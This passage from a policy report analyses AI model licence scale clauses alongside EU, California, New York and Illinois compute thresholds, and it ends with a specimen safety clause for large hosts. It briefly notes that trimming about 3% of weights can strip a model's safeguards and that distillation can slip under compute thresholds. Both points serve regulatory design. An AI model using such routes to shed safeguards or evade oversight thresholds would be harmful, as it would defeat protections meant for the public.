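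Kimi K2.5 is the hardest case. It came out in January 2026, too late to qualify for the extra time given to older models. The only term in doubt is the requirement that large products display a label. In Moonshot's favour, the Commission allows attribution requirements, and large companies need no permission and pay nothing. The Commission's example of a forbidden user threshold also involves "additional licensing", which K2.5's terms don't require.

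There are two arguments against treating Moonshot's label as attribution. The Commission describes attribution mainly as crediting the authors and keeping their copyright notice when someone distributes the model, whereas Moonshot requires a label on the screen of a finished product, even if the company behind the product never distributes the model. A prominent label on a product with 100 million users is also valuable advertising, which could count as monetisation because the Commission does not limit that term to charging a price. On balance, the label probably passes as attribution, since the company remains free to do everything that a smaller one can. The size condition makes this less certain than it would be if everyone had to show the label.

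Moonshot also has to publish information about K2.5's architecture and use. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* notes that the weights are public but the project's GitHub repository contains no training code. The missing code doesn't affect the EU exemption, which requires neither training code nor training data.

Kimi K3 is an easier case. Moonshot requires larger hosts to sign an agreement, which amounts to a separate licence for a specific use and, if Moonshot charges, a payment above a certain scale. Moonshot has at least stopped calling the licence "modified MIT", as Willison (2026) points out. Devstral 2's licence still has that title, yet its revenue limit would disqualify it for the same reasons.

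A Responsible AI Licence (RAIL) has no size threshold, so whether it qualifies for the exemption depends on its list of forbidden uses. A ban on exploiting children clearly addresses a significant risk. A ban on giving medical advice is more doubtful, because it covers a careful hospital as well as a fraudulent clinic, and a ban on disparaging people would cover a rude restaurant review. The duty to pass the list on is less of a problem, since the Commission allows developers to require comparable terms downstream. The guidelines don't specify whether one excessive ban disqualifies the whole licence. A developer that wanted the exemption would do better to write a short list of serious harms than to copy a standard list that also bans uses it merely disapproves of.

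### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The EU's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers from them that the Office expects providers to have already checked whether the rules apply to them, prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Developers that believe they are exempt need a clear reason for not having taken these steps.

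In response to a question about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before. A recall would not reach copies of open weights that people had already downloaded.

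The incidents still dominated enforcement in late November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission is not known to have challenged any developer's claim that its licence is open source, or to have revised the July 2025 guidelines. It has promised to review them when experience or court rulings make it necessary.

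CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these are not enough, so a dispute might never become public. For now, developers decide for themselves whether their licences qualify for the exemption. The companies that build on their models have the best reason to object, because they lose documentation when a developer wrongly claims it. They can complain through a reporting channel that the AI Office has opened for them.

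### The Open Source Initiative's objection

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has used roughly the same definition of open-source software since 1998. The two most relevant of its ten criteria prohibit a licence from discriminating against any person or group and from restricting use of the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The OSI's 2024 definition of open-source AI likewise requires that people can use a system for any purpose without asking permission.

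Llama 4's licence breaks both criteria because it excludes a group of very large companies and its use policy excludes fields such as military work. The OSI made the same two objections to Llama 2 within days of its release in July 2023.

The OSI's reasons are mostly practical. It wants as many people as possible to be able to contribute, including those who work for large companies. It also wants businesses to adopt open-source software without checking every licence for hidden restrictions. A company that has approved Apache 2.0 can use thousands of programs under that licence without consulting its lawyers again. Developers can also combine programs without tracking restrictions from several licences, which users of NVIDIA's models sometimes have to do.

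A licence that excludes Amazon also affects smaller companies. A start-up that can't run a large model on its own machines depends on hosts, which may need permission under the same licence. If the threshold continues to apply over time, the start-up may also exceed it later.

Bans on harmful uses face a different objection, which is that people disagree about which purposes are harmful. An open licence keeps the author from deciding for everyone else, and the OSI leaves that decision to the law. Its commentary on the definition allows a licence to remind users of export controls but not to make compliance a condition, because the licence would still bind users if a government later relaxed the controls.

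Supporters of safety terms reply that general-purpose models differ from most of the software the OSI wrote its definition for. The same weights can translate a letter or help someone write malware, and the developer often knows better than a legislator where the model is unreliable. Laws also take years to pass. A standard list of forbidden uses would answer much of the practical objection, since a company could approve it once, as it does with Apache 2.0. Many supporters are also willing to give up the name "open source".

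Programmers had this argument about software before it extended to AI models. In 2019 Coraline Ada Ehmke published the Hippocratic License, which forbids people to use software to violate human rights, and the OSI asked her not to describe it as open source. The OSI's case is strongest against long, vague lists of banned uses, which burden honest users and do little to stop malicious ones. It is weaker against a short ban on uses such as biological weapons, which barely burdens honest users, although such a ban may add little to the criminal law.

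Even people who accept the OSI's definition disagree about Kimi K2's label. In July 2025 Stefano Maffulli, then the OSI's executive director, wrote on the licence-discussion list in a personal capacity that some people considered the licence's credit clause incompatible with the definition, and he asked what others thought. Requiring a credit doesn't by itself disqualify a licence, since in 2007 the OSI approved the Common Public Attribution License, which requires one on the user's screen. But that requirement applies to everyone, while Moonshot's applies only to large products.

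The table compares the likely results under the two tests for a model without systemic risk whose developer meets the other conditions of the EU exemption. The last column covers only the licence, since the OSI's AI definition also requires training code and information about the data.

| Terms of release | EU exemption | OSI's software definition |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, open download | Available | Meets it |
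| Apache 2.0, download in exchange for marketing data | Lost | Meets it |
| Kimi K2.5, a label above a threshold | Probably available | Disputed |
| OpenRAIL-M, a list of forbidden uses | Depends on the list | Fails |
| GLM-5.3, a security review for the largest hosts | Probably lost | Fails |
| Llama 4, permission above 700 million users | Lost | Fails |
| Kimi K3, an agreement for hosts above $20 million | Lost | Fails |

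### Licences that leave out Europe

Some developers respond to regulation by refusing to license a model where they expect legal trouble. In July 2024 Meta told Axios that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal models, which can read images as well as text, from the EU because it found European regulation unpredictable. Axios reported that Meta's concern was data protection law, which affects training on Europeans' posts and photos, rather than the AI Act.

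Meta applied this policy to the image-reading versions of Llama 3.2 and then to Llama 4. Every published Llama 4 model can read images, so the exclusion covers the whole family. The Llama 4 licence grants worldwide rights and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for Europeans. The exclusion is easy to miss because it appears only in the acceptable use policy, which the licence incorporates through a link. Under that policy, Meta withholds the rights from individuals who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there, but allows them to use finished products that contain the model.

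Tencent's exclusion of the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea is broader, because it forbids anyone to use the Hunyuan models or their outputs in those places. Tencent gives no reason in the licence. The AI Act can't be the whole explanation, because it doesn't apply in the United Kingdom or South Korea. All three places do, however, have strict data protection laws.

These exclusions also fail to meet the OSI's open-source definition, because they discriminate against people by location. Like other licence terms, they mainly restrain people who care about complying. They are nearly useless as a safety measure, because they leave the model just as capable and just as easy to copy. They mainly limit the developer's legal exposure.

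### Who answers for a model when its developer has excluded the EU

When a developer avoids its duties by excluding Europe, paragraph 59 of the Commission's guidelines makes someone else the model's provider. Without this rule, companies elsewhere could build the model into products and sell them to Europeans, and nobody would be responsible for the model.

Suppose Larkfield, the invented note-taking company, is based outside the EU, builds Hunyuan-Large into its app and starts selling the app in France. The Commission then treats the model as being on the EU market. Normally Tencent would be the model's provider, even though it first released the model elsewhere. But Larkfield becomes the provider if Tencent has excluded the model's distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products.

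Larkfield would then need technical documentation for a model it didn't train, a copyright policy, a summary of the training data and a representative in the EU. It probably couldn't write an adequate summary, because only Tencent knows what the data contained. Larkfield couldn't claim the open-source exemption, since Tencent's terms limit both territory and scale. The maximum fine is at least 15 million euros, which is most of what Larkfield earns in a year. The Commission would be unlikely to fine a small company that much, but investors might not want to rely on that.

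This is much harsher than the treatment of companies that modify a model, which normally become providers only after very heavy retraining. Even then, their duties are limited to the changes they made. Larkfield would be responsible for the whole model without having changed it. It would also be using Hunyuan in France without a licence. For most companies, the sensible response is to choose another model for their European customers.

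Paragraph 59 is easier to defend as a deterrent than as a way to get good documentation. It puts the duties on a company that can't fulfil them well, but it also discourages that company from selling Europeans a model whose developer refuses to take responsibility for it.

Meta's exclusion would probably not shift its duties in this way. The exclusion depends on where the licensee is based, so an American company may build Llama 4 into an app and sell it in France, and Meta expressly allows Europeans to use such an app. A French start-up, however, couldn't use the model even for an app that it sold only in the United States. Because these terms don't clearly exclude the EU market, Meta would remain the provider. Meta wrote them three months before the Commission published its guidelines, so it can't have had paragraph 59 in mind.

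The paragraph leaves the position of hosts uncertain. It describes a company that builds the model into a product, whereas a host may sell only access to Hunyuan. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission counts offering a model through an API or a cloud service as placing it on the market. A host that was first to do this in the EU, against Tencent's terms, might therefore become the provider as well, but the Commission gives no such example.

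## How scale clauses compare with compute thresholds in law

Tencent may be able to shift its duties for Hunyuan onto another company by excluding Europe, but it can't change the duties themselves, which depend mainly on how much computation went into training the model. Legislators in California, New York and Illinois also use a cutoff based on training computation, known as a compute threshold. Like a scale clause, it picks out a few large cases with a single number, but it is based on the computation used to train a model rather than the size of the company using it.

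### The current thresholds

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The totals are so large that lawmakers write them as powers of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is ten times as much computation as 10^25 FLOP.

A developer can estimate its training compute from its hardware. The European Commission's method is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. If a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, and achieves half that speed, it passes 10^25 FLOP after about 23 days.

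| Threshold | Where it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | EU | Write documentation, follow a copyright policy and summarise the training data |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU | All of the above, and also notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure |
| 10^26 FLOP | California now, New York from 2027, Illinois in stages from 2027 | Publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents |
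| 10^26 FLOP, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year | California now, New York from 2027, Illinois from 2028 | All of the above, and also publish and follow a safety framework |

The Commission set the lower European threshold, 10^23 FLOP, in its guidelines and treats it as indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model even if it took 10^24 FLOP to train, and an unusually versatile model can qualify below 10^23.

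The AI Act sets the figure of 10^25 and presumes that a model above it has systemic risk. A developer can try to show that its model is not among the most advanced, but it has the burden of proof and must meet the extra duties while the Commission decides. It can't win an exemption by pointing to added safeguards, because the Commission regards those as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none. The Commission can adjust the figure as technology changes.

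California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, including any later fine-tuning (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's database of AI laws). A "large frontier developer" is one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers face the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller ones must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but SB 53 sets no fine if they don't.

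California's revenue test looks much like the Kimi K3 clause in that it includes affiliates' revenue, though its threshold is 25 times Moonshot's. California measures the revenue of the company that made the model, while Moonshot measures that of its customers. California also defines an affiliate as a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, a date that Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) still gave in November. The Act's definitions, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026), have the same two figures as California's because of an amendment earlier in 2026. Before that, New York also used compute to decide which developers were large, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amendment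 replaced that test with one based on revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York is stricter than California in some other ways. The New York State Assembly's amending bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Large developers must file a statement of who owns them, renew it every two years and share the cost of the state office that oversees them. That office can write new reporting rules without returning to the legislature.

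Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law with the same two thresholds, as American Legal Blogger reports. From 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect, the developers it covers must publish transparency reports and safety frameworks. They must also undergo an audit by an independent third party, which the other two states don't require. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because a frontier developer will operate in all of them. Congress had not passed a comprehensive law by September, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026). If it does, developers may be able to meet some state duties by following equivalent federal standards.

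### Laws that count users

European law also has thresholds for reach, which are closer to a scale clause. The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if its compute is below 10^25, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act. Most of the criteria describe the model, such as its number of parameters or its test results, but two concern its users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission can also consider the number of registered end users, for which the Annex sets no figure.

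When a model reaches 10,000 business users, new duties apply only if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

The word "registered" suits a company that sells access to a closed model, because every customer has an account, but it suits open weights badly. A business that downloads Kimi K2.5 and runs it privately does not have to register with anyone, and one that uses K2.5 through a host has registered with the host. Moonshot might have far more than 10,000 European business users without the company or the Commission being able to show it.

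The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers online platforms and search engines, sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Once the Commission designates a service above that figure, the company must assess and reduce the risks its service creates for society and pay for a yearly independent audit. Most scale clauses impose no safety duties on companies that cross their thresholds.

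The DSA also deals with several problems that the licences leave open. Platforms have to publish their European user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission can rely on other evidence if it doubts them. A designated service has four months before the extra duties begin. It loses its designation only after a full year below the threshold, whereas under Mistral's Devstral 2 licence a company can lose and regain its rights from one month to the next.

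Even so, companies dispute how their users are counted. The fashion retailer Zalando, which sells its own goods alongside those of other sellers, argued that only the roughly 30 million customers who saw other sellers' goods should count. The Commission counted all 83 million. In September 2025 the EU's General Court sided with the Commission, because Zalando could not show which customers had seen only its own goods. No comparable ruling exists to settle a disagreement with Alibaba over what "active user" means.

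*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, discusses a model's impact, such as its number of users, as one possible basis for a threshold. The legislature cited the report in SB 53 but based the law's thresholds on compute and revenue. It did use a threshold based on monthly users in the AI Transparency Act, a separate law on AI-generated content.

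### The triggers side by side

The table compares a typical scale clause with the compute thresholds and the DSA.

| | Scale clause | Compute threshold | DSA user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Companies that use or host the model | The developer, or someone who retrains the model heavily | Online platforms and search engines |
| When they know | On release day for a snapshot test, otherwise whenever they grow | Usually before training starts | When they count their users, twice a year |
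| What the number stands for | Ability to pay, or rivalry with the developer | How capable the model is | How many people a fault could reach |
| How to avoid it | Use a small subsidiary, or get a copy that has lost its terms | Distil a larger model, or use methods that need less training | Argue about who is a user |
| Who enforces it | The developer, if it finds out | The Commission or a state attorney general | Mainly the Commission |
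| What follows | A request for permission, a payment or a label | Tests, documents and incident reports | Risk assessments and audits |
| How it ages | A snapshot list goes stale, while sums of money lose value slowly | Quickly, as chips and training methods improve | Slowly, with the population |

California's SB 53 includes useful criteria for judging thresholds. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can check, and that let developers know early whether the law applies to them.

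Compute can be determined earliest. The Commission expects a developer to estimate the total before the main training run, since it has to reserve the chips anyway, and to give notice within two weeks of learning that it will pass 10^25 FLOP. Outsiders can check the figure only roughly, and only if the developer publishes enough about the model. Revenue is easier to check, at least for listed companies, but a growing company may not know until December whether it will cross the threshold. Meta's snapshot of 700 million users meets all three of California's tests, since it is early, simple and fairly easy to check, but exceeding that number triggers no safety duty.

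Compute thresholds in law apply to the companies that train models, while scale clauses apply to those that use or host them on a large scale. SB 53 covers whoever trains a frontier model, so a cloud company that only hosts one has no duties under it, even if it serves the model to millions of people. New York's Act is slightly less clear. It requires large frontier developers to file a statement, but its penalties paragraph refers to "any person" who operates "a large frontier model", a term the Act doesn't define. This is probably loose drafting, though a careful host might ask the state about it. A clause like Z.ai's security review, which applies to very large hosts, therefore covers companies that the American laws mostly don't.

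Scale clauses and compute thresholds can also interact. Under SB 53, a developer's transparency report must list any generally applicable restrictions on the use of its model, presumably including a scale clause and a list of forbidden uses. The law also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A large developer that described a licence term as a safeguard, while knowing that it never checked for breaches, would be taking a legal risk.

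Private licence terms can cost a company more than public penalties. If a cloud company earned 20 million dollars a year from K3 and accepted the 30% share that Moonshot reportedly asked for, it would pay Moonshot 6 million a year, six times California's maximum penalty for one violation, although a developer can commit several.

### Composer 2 under a licence and under the AI Act

Cursor's dispute with Moonshot over a missing label shows how differently the two kinds of threshold apply to the same company. Under the Kimi K2.5 licence, only the size of Cursor's product mattered, and its revenue was far above the threshold of 20 million dollars a month. Applying the AI Act requires estimating how much compute went into Kimi K2.5 and how much Cursor added to make Composer 2.

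The usual shortcut for a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (one multiplication and one addition), and working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more.

Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion of them for any one token, a design known as a mixture of experts. Moonshot trained it on about 30.5 trillion tokens, including those it had already used for Kimi K2. This gives

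6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30.5 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is below 10^25.

The estimate for K2.5 should use the 32 billion active parameters, not the full trillion. Using all of them would give about 1.8 × 10^26 operations, above even California's threshold. The European Commission defines the parameter count in this formula as the total, but it offers the formula only for some "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Its general method multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, and inactive parameters perform no operations.

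The estimate leaves out some compute that the Commission would count, such as reinforcement learning and the generation of private training data. These would have to add about 70% to take K2.5 over 10^25. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that industry observers in mid-2025 put all training after the first stage at 10 to 20% of a model's total. At 20%, K2.5's total would be about 7.3 × 10^24, still under the threshold. Moonshot therefore probably has only the ordinary duties for this model, though it could settle the question by publishing its own figure.

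Cursor said that about a quarter of the compute in Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from its own training. If so, the total is about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor contributed about 1.8 × 10^25.

The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. A third of K2.5's total is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and Cursor used nine times as much. This ratio doesn't depend on the estimate for K2.5. If K2.5 accounted for a quarter of the final model's training compute, Cursor used three times as much compute as Moonshot, which is nine times the threshold.

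This result depends on what Cursor included in its three quarters. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to changing the parameters. In reinforcement learning, a developer may use more compute on the model's attempts at a task than on learning from the scores, and it isn't clear whether compute used on the attempts counts as direct. But Cursor would still be above the threshold if at least a ninth of its own compute qualified.

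Composer 2 probably crosses the 10^25 threshold as well. When a developer starts from existing weights, the Commission adds the compute used to train them to the new model's total. On these figures, Cursor's own compute would be enough without Moonshot's. The model would fall below the threshold only if the estimate were more than 2.3 times too high. So Cursor apparently took a model that Moonshot had released below the threshold and turned it into one presumed to have systemic risk.

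Since Cursor offers Composer 2 inside an editor that Europeans can use, it would then have had to notify the Commission and meet the other duties for models with systemic risk, although its documentation would need to cover only what it changed. Cursor could argue that a coding model is too narrow to be general-purpose, or that Composer 2 is not among the most advanced models. Both arguments look difficult, because the Commission counts code as text, Composer 2 started from a general model, and Cursor called it "frontier-level" in its launch post.

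The same model's training compute is less than a quarter of California's threshold. Cursor's revenue of over 2 billion dollars a year doesn't matter there, because the revenue test applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

Two invented companies each meet one trigger but not the other. Larkfield, now earning 25 million dollars a month from its note-taking app, meets the licence's scale trigger. It fine-tunes K2.5 on a billion tokens of its own text, which takes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the amount that would make it a provider under the law. A new start-up with rich investors and no revenue meets only the law's compute trigger when it does the same training as Cursor and offers the result in Europe.

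| Company | Kimi K2.5 licence | EU one-third rule | EU 10^25 threshold | California's 10^26 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Label required | Becomes a provider | Probably above | Below |
| Larkfield | Label required | Does not become a provider | Below | Below |
| The start-up | No label | Becomes a provider | Probably above | Below |

Moonshot's clause treats Cursor and Larkfield the same way, although only Cursor has made a substantially new model. Cursor's version reaches far more people than the start-up's, but the AI Act makes no distinction between the two companies.

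### The case for counting compute

Supporters of compute thresholds can point out that training a very large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, both of which regulators can track. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that "scaling laws", the statistical relationships between the resources that go into a model and how well it performs, have let governments predict roughly what the next model will be able to do. Only a few large companies can afford to reach the top thresholds, so regulators can concentrate on them and leave everyone else alone.

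A trigger that applies before release is especially useful for open weights. A threshold based on users can apply only after people have begun to use the model, when they may already have copies that nobody can recall. A law with a compute threshold can require developers to test a model while they can still decide not to publish it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who are critics of compute thresholds, explain why it is difficult to regulate models based on their dangerous properties instead. Researchers don't agree on how to measure these properties, which may emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. A developer would also have a reason not to look for them if finding one brought it under the law. Compute thresholds avoid this second problem because a developer gains nothing by not knowing what its model can do.

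The European Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for capability but defends it as the most suitable one at present. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in a single number, which a developer can estimate within the permitted margin of 30%. A customer's revenue has no comparable connection to what a model can do.

### Where training compute misleads

The main objection to compute thresholds is that a model's abilities depend less and less on the compute used in its first, longest stage of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate this with SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, on the expectation that the next generation would be larger. But OpenAI's next model, o1, advanced because the company had trained it to reason at length before answering. A much smaller version,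 o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold, yet it beat many leading models at coding and mathematics.

Reasoning models create a second difficulty, because they do better at many tasks when they have longer to think. That extra compute is used after training, so it isn't counted in the training total. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't control how much of it others use. A host with many chips can let the model think for an hour, or run a hundred copies on parts of the same problem, and may get results that the developer never saw in testing. This is a reason to pay attention to large hosts, although revenue is a crude guide to how many chips a host has.

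Distillation is another way to keep a capable model below a compute threshold. Suppose a frontier model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and activates 300 billion parameters per token. Another company uses it to generate a trillion tokens of private training data. Generation takes about two operations per active parameter per token, or 6 × 10^23 FLOP in total. The company then trains a 30-billion-parameter model on that data and nine trillion other tokens, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the Commission's rules, the company counts the compute for generation and for its own training, but not for training the frontier model. The total is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a quarter of the systemic-risk threshold and about 1% of the compute used to train the frontier model.

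The European Commission has some protection against distilled models escaping the compute threshold. If the same developer made the distilled model and the original, the Commission may treat the distilled model as a later stage of the original. It can also designate a model below the threshold once it realises how capable the model is. American law offers less protection. The New York State Senate's earlier text of the RAISE Act covered any model that a developer made by distilling a frontier model, however little compute it used. The 2026 definition leaves this out, as does California's. Tencent's and Stability AI's licences go further than the law in this one respect, because their scale clauses extend to models that people train on the original's outputs.

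Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulators can define training compute for long. They ask whether a developer should count synthetic data generation, training runs that fail and restart, or the learning that a model might one day do continuously while in use. Companies would have an incentive to count in whatever way keeps them just below the threshold, and regulators would have to audit them.

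Two weeks after they published, the Commission answered some of these questions. It counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data the developer throws away, but not the compute used for research experiments that only inform the staff. These answers are usable but intricate, and they differ from California's SB 53. That law lists the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer could reach different totals for the same model under the EU and California rules. The two authors feared a similar patchwork among American states, but it hasn't appeared so far because New York copied California's wording.

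The worry about later training seems to have been justified. Observers put such training at no more than a fifth of the total in 2025, but Cursor did about three quarters of Composer 2's training after it took over the base model. Whether Composer 2 is classified as having systemic risk now depends on how the Commission counts compute from later training, which hardly mattered when legislators chose the threshold.

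A fixed threshold can also become too broad. As chips get cheaper, more developers will pass 10^26, including some far behind the frontier, and regulators will spend their limited time on them. California's revenue test reduces this problem by sparing smaller companies the heaviest duties, and the yearly review gives the state a way to notice it. But the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact. The threshold could also prove too narrow. In SB 53, the legislature accepts that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need another law.

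Thresholds set in money go out of date much more slowly than compute thresholds. At 3% inflation, a threshold of 500 million dollars would take about 23 years to lose half its real value.

### Regulating the company instead

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law cover large developers as companies, an approach they call entity-based regulation. Their sample wording would apply to anyone who spent more than a billion dollars developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They would accept other figures, or a test based only on compute spending.

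Some proponents of regulating AI developers rather than individual models compare developers to banks. A drug stays the same once it has left the factory, so regulators approve each product. But a financial product can become risky overnight if the bank behind it fails, so regulators supervise the bank. These proponents argue that a frontier developer is more like a bank because it keeps changing its models and the way they work together. Some of its risks also don't come from any one model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to screen an employee who sabotages its systems, or use an unreleased model to trade on financial markets.

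Spending is also easier to track than compute. The list of companies that spend a billion dollars a year on AI changes less often than the list of leading models, and accountants can check the spending. A high threshold exempts start-ups but would still cover a developer that finds a cheaper way to train a powerful model, as long as its total spending stayed high. This answers most of the objections to compute thresholds about efficiency, reasoning and small models.

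The three American state laws already go partly in this direction by using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to decide which of them have the heaviest duties. Some of those duties cover the company's overall conduct, including how it uses its models internally and protects unreleased weights. Revenue is probably the weaker choice for open-weight developers, though, because a company that gives its models away might spend a billion dollars on research and earn very little. It would then escape California's heavier duties unless it had affiliates with high revenue.

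A spending test also has gaps. It would miss a small team that got dangerous results cheaply, perhaps by distilling someone else's model. Subsidised computing, which the House committees say some Chinese developers receive, could make a large project look inexpensive. The sample wording also refers to "an individual or entity" and doesn't add together the spending of related companies, although the authors mention closely related groups elsewhere. A group could stay under the threshold by dividing its research among several subsidiaries, just as it might use a small subsidiary to stay below a carelessly drafted scale clause.

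Entity-based regulation resembles a scale clause in form, because both apply according to a company's accounts, regardless of the model, but entity-based regulation applies to developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that the companies that build frontier systems, or others acting for them, will also control the most widely used ones, which is reasonable for closed models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, however, a host that has never trained a model can serve it to millions of people, and Ball and Ramakrishnan's billion-dollar test would not apply to that host.

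## What a scale clause written for safety would need

A developer could use a scale clause to impose safety duties on large hosts, which laws on frontier AI mostly don't do. Its drafter has to choose how to measure scale, what duties to impose and who can enforce them.

### What to count and how high to set the figure

The number of users is the closest measure of how many people a faulty model could hurt, but hosts can't see most of those users. Revenue is easy to audit but is a poor measure of use. A drafter could also drop the threshold and bind everyone who hosts the model for others, but a student who shares a model with friends would then have the same duties as Amazon.

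A threshold counted in tokens suits hosts better, because most hosts bill by the token and so already keep the records, and because the total tracks actual use. Tokens are still an uneven measure of risk, since a model that reasons at length may use many times more of them than another model to answer the same question. This matters less in a licence than in a statute, because a licence covers only one model.

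The table shows what different threshold levels would mean for Kimi K3. It uses the same assumptions as before: one dangerous error in 100,000 exchanges, 2,000 tokens per exchange, and Moonshot's list prices with five input tokens for each output token.

| Tokens a month | Exchanges a day | Dangerous errors a day | Monthly sales at list price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 83,000 | About 1 | $25,000 |
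| 100 billion | 1.7 million | 17 | $500,000 |
| 1 trillion | 17 million | 167 | $5 million |

Airbnb's support assistant would be close to the threshold in the first row. A threshold that low would cover many companies that spend too little on the model to pay anyone to supervise it. At a trillion tokens, only very large hosts would have duties, and a malicious customer could use any of the others. A threshold of 100 billion seems a fair compromise for K3, because a host of that size sells about $6 million of access a year and sees enough errors to notice patterns. For a model priced at a tenth as much, the same threshold would cover hosts with a tenth of the sales, so each model needs its own figure.

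For safety, an ongoing test of usage works better than a single measurement, and a three-month average would prevent one busy month from triggering the clause. The clause could sensibly follow the timing in the EU's Digital Services Act, which gives platforms four months to prepare and ends their duties only after a full year below the threshold.

### Which duties to attach

Keeping the model's safeguards is the easiest duty to check, because anyone with an account can test whether the service still refuses dangerous requests. A plain ban on removing safeguards would miss accidental damage. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which deleting 3% of a model's weights removed its safeguards, so a host that trims a model to run it more cheaply could weaken them without meaning to. A better clause would require a certain result on a fixed set of tests and let the host choose how to achieve it.

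This works only if the developer publishes usable tests. Chae and colleagues found that many developers give general warnings without describing what they tested. They propose a standard "safety card" that records, for example, how often a model refuses direct requests for harmful help, requests framed as role-play, and requests that escalate over several messages. A licence could require large hosts to at least match those results. The developer would still be reporting on its own model, and could choose tests that are easy to pass.

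Incident reports are useful if they reach someone who can act on them. Sending them only to the developer would be awkward for an American host of a Chinese model, and would fail if the developer lost interest. A public report that leaves out customer data would avoid both problems, although a host may describe its own failures vaguely.

Checking every customer's identity would greatly reduce privacy for little gain, since most people ask for nothing dangerous. Checks make more sense for customers who want the model to refuse fewer requests, such as a security firm that tests its clients' networks.

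An independent audit is the most expensive duty, but it can verify both the token count and the host's conduct. Auditors also have more guidance than they used to. In 2026, California adopted laws that set what the governor's office calls the first American standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

The clause should not also require permission or payment. A developer that is free to refuse a host for any reason can use a safety clause to shut out a rival, and the EU tolerates safety terms only if they are based on objective criteria. A developer that wants a share of revenue can ask for it in a separate clause.

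### A specimen clause

Here is one way to write these choices down, for a model like K3:

> 1. This clause applies to you if you let outsiders use the Model and have processed an average of more than 100 billion tokens a month for them over the past three months. The count covers every token the Model reads or writes for them on machines you own or rent, including repeated input and hidden reasoning. It combines all fine-tuned copies of the Model and all companies under common control with yours. In a dispute, you must prove your count.
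>
> 2. From four months after you pass that figure, you may offer the Model to outsiders only if you:
>
>    (a) match the original Model's results on the safety tests published with it, except for customers whose identity and purpose you have checked;
>
>    (b) cut off customers who you know are using it to attack computer systems or make weapons;
>
>    (c) publish an account of each serious incident within 15 days, without customers' data; and
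>
>    (d) publish an independent auditor's yearly report on your count and these duties.
>
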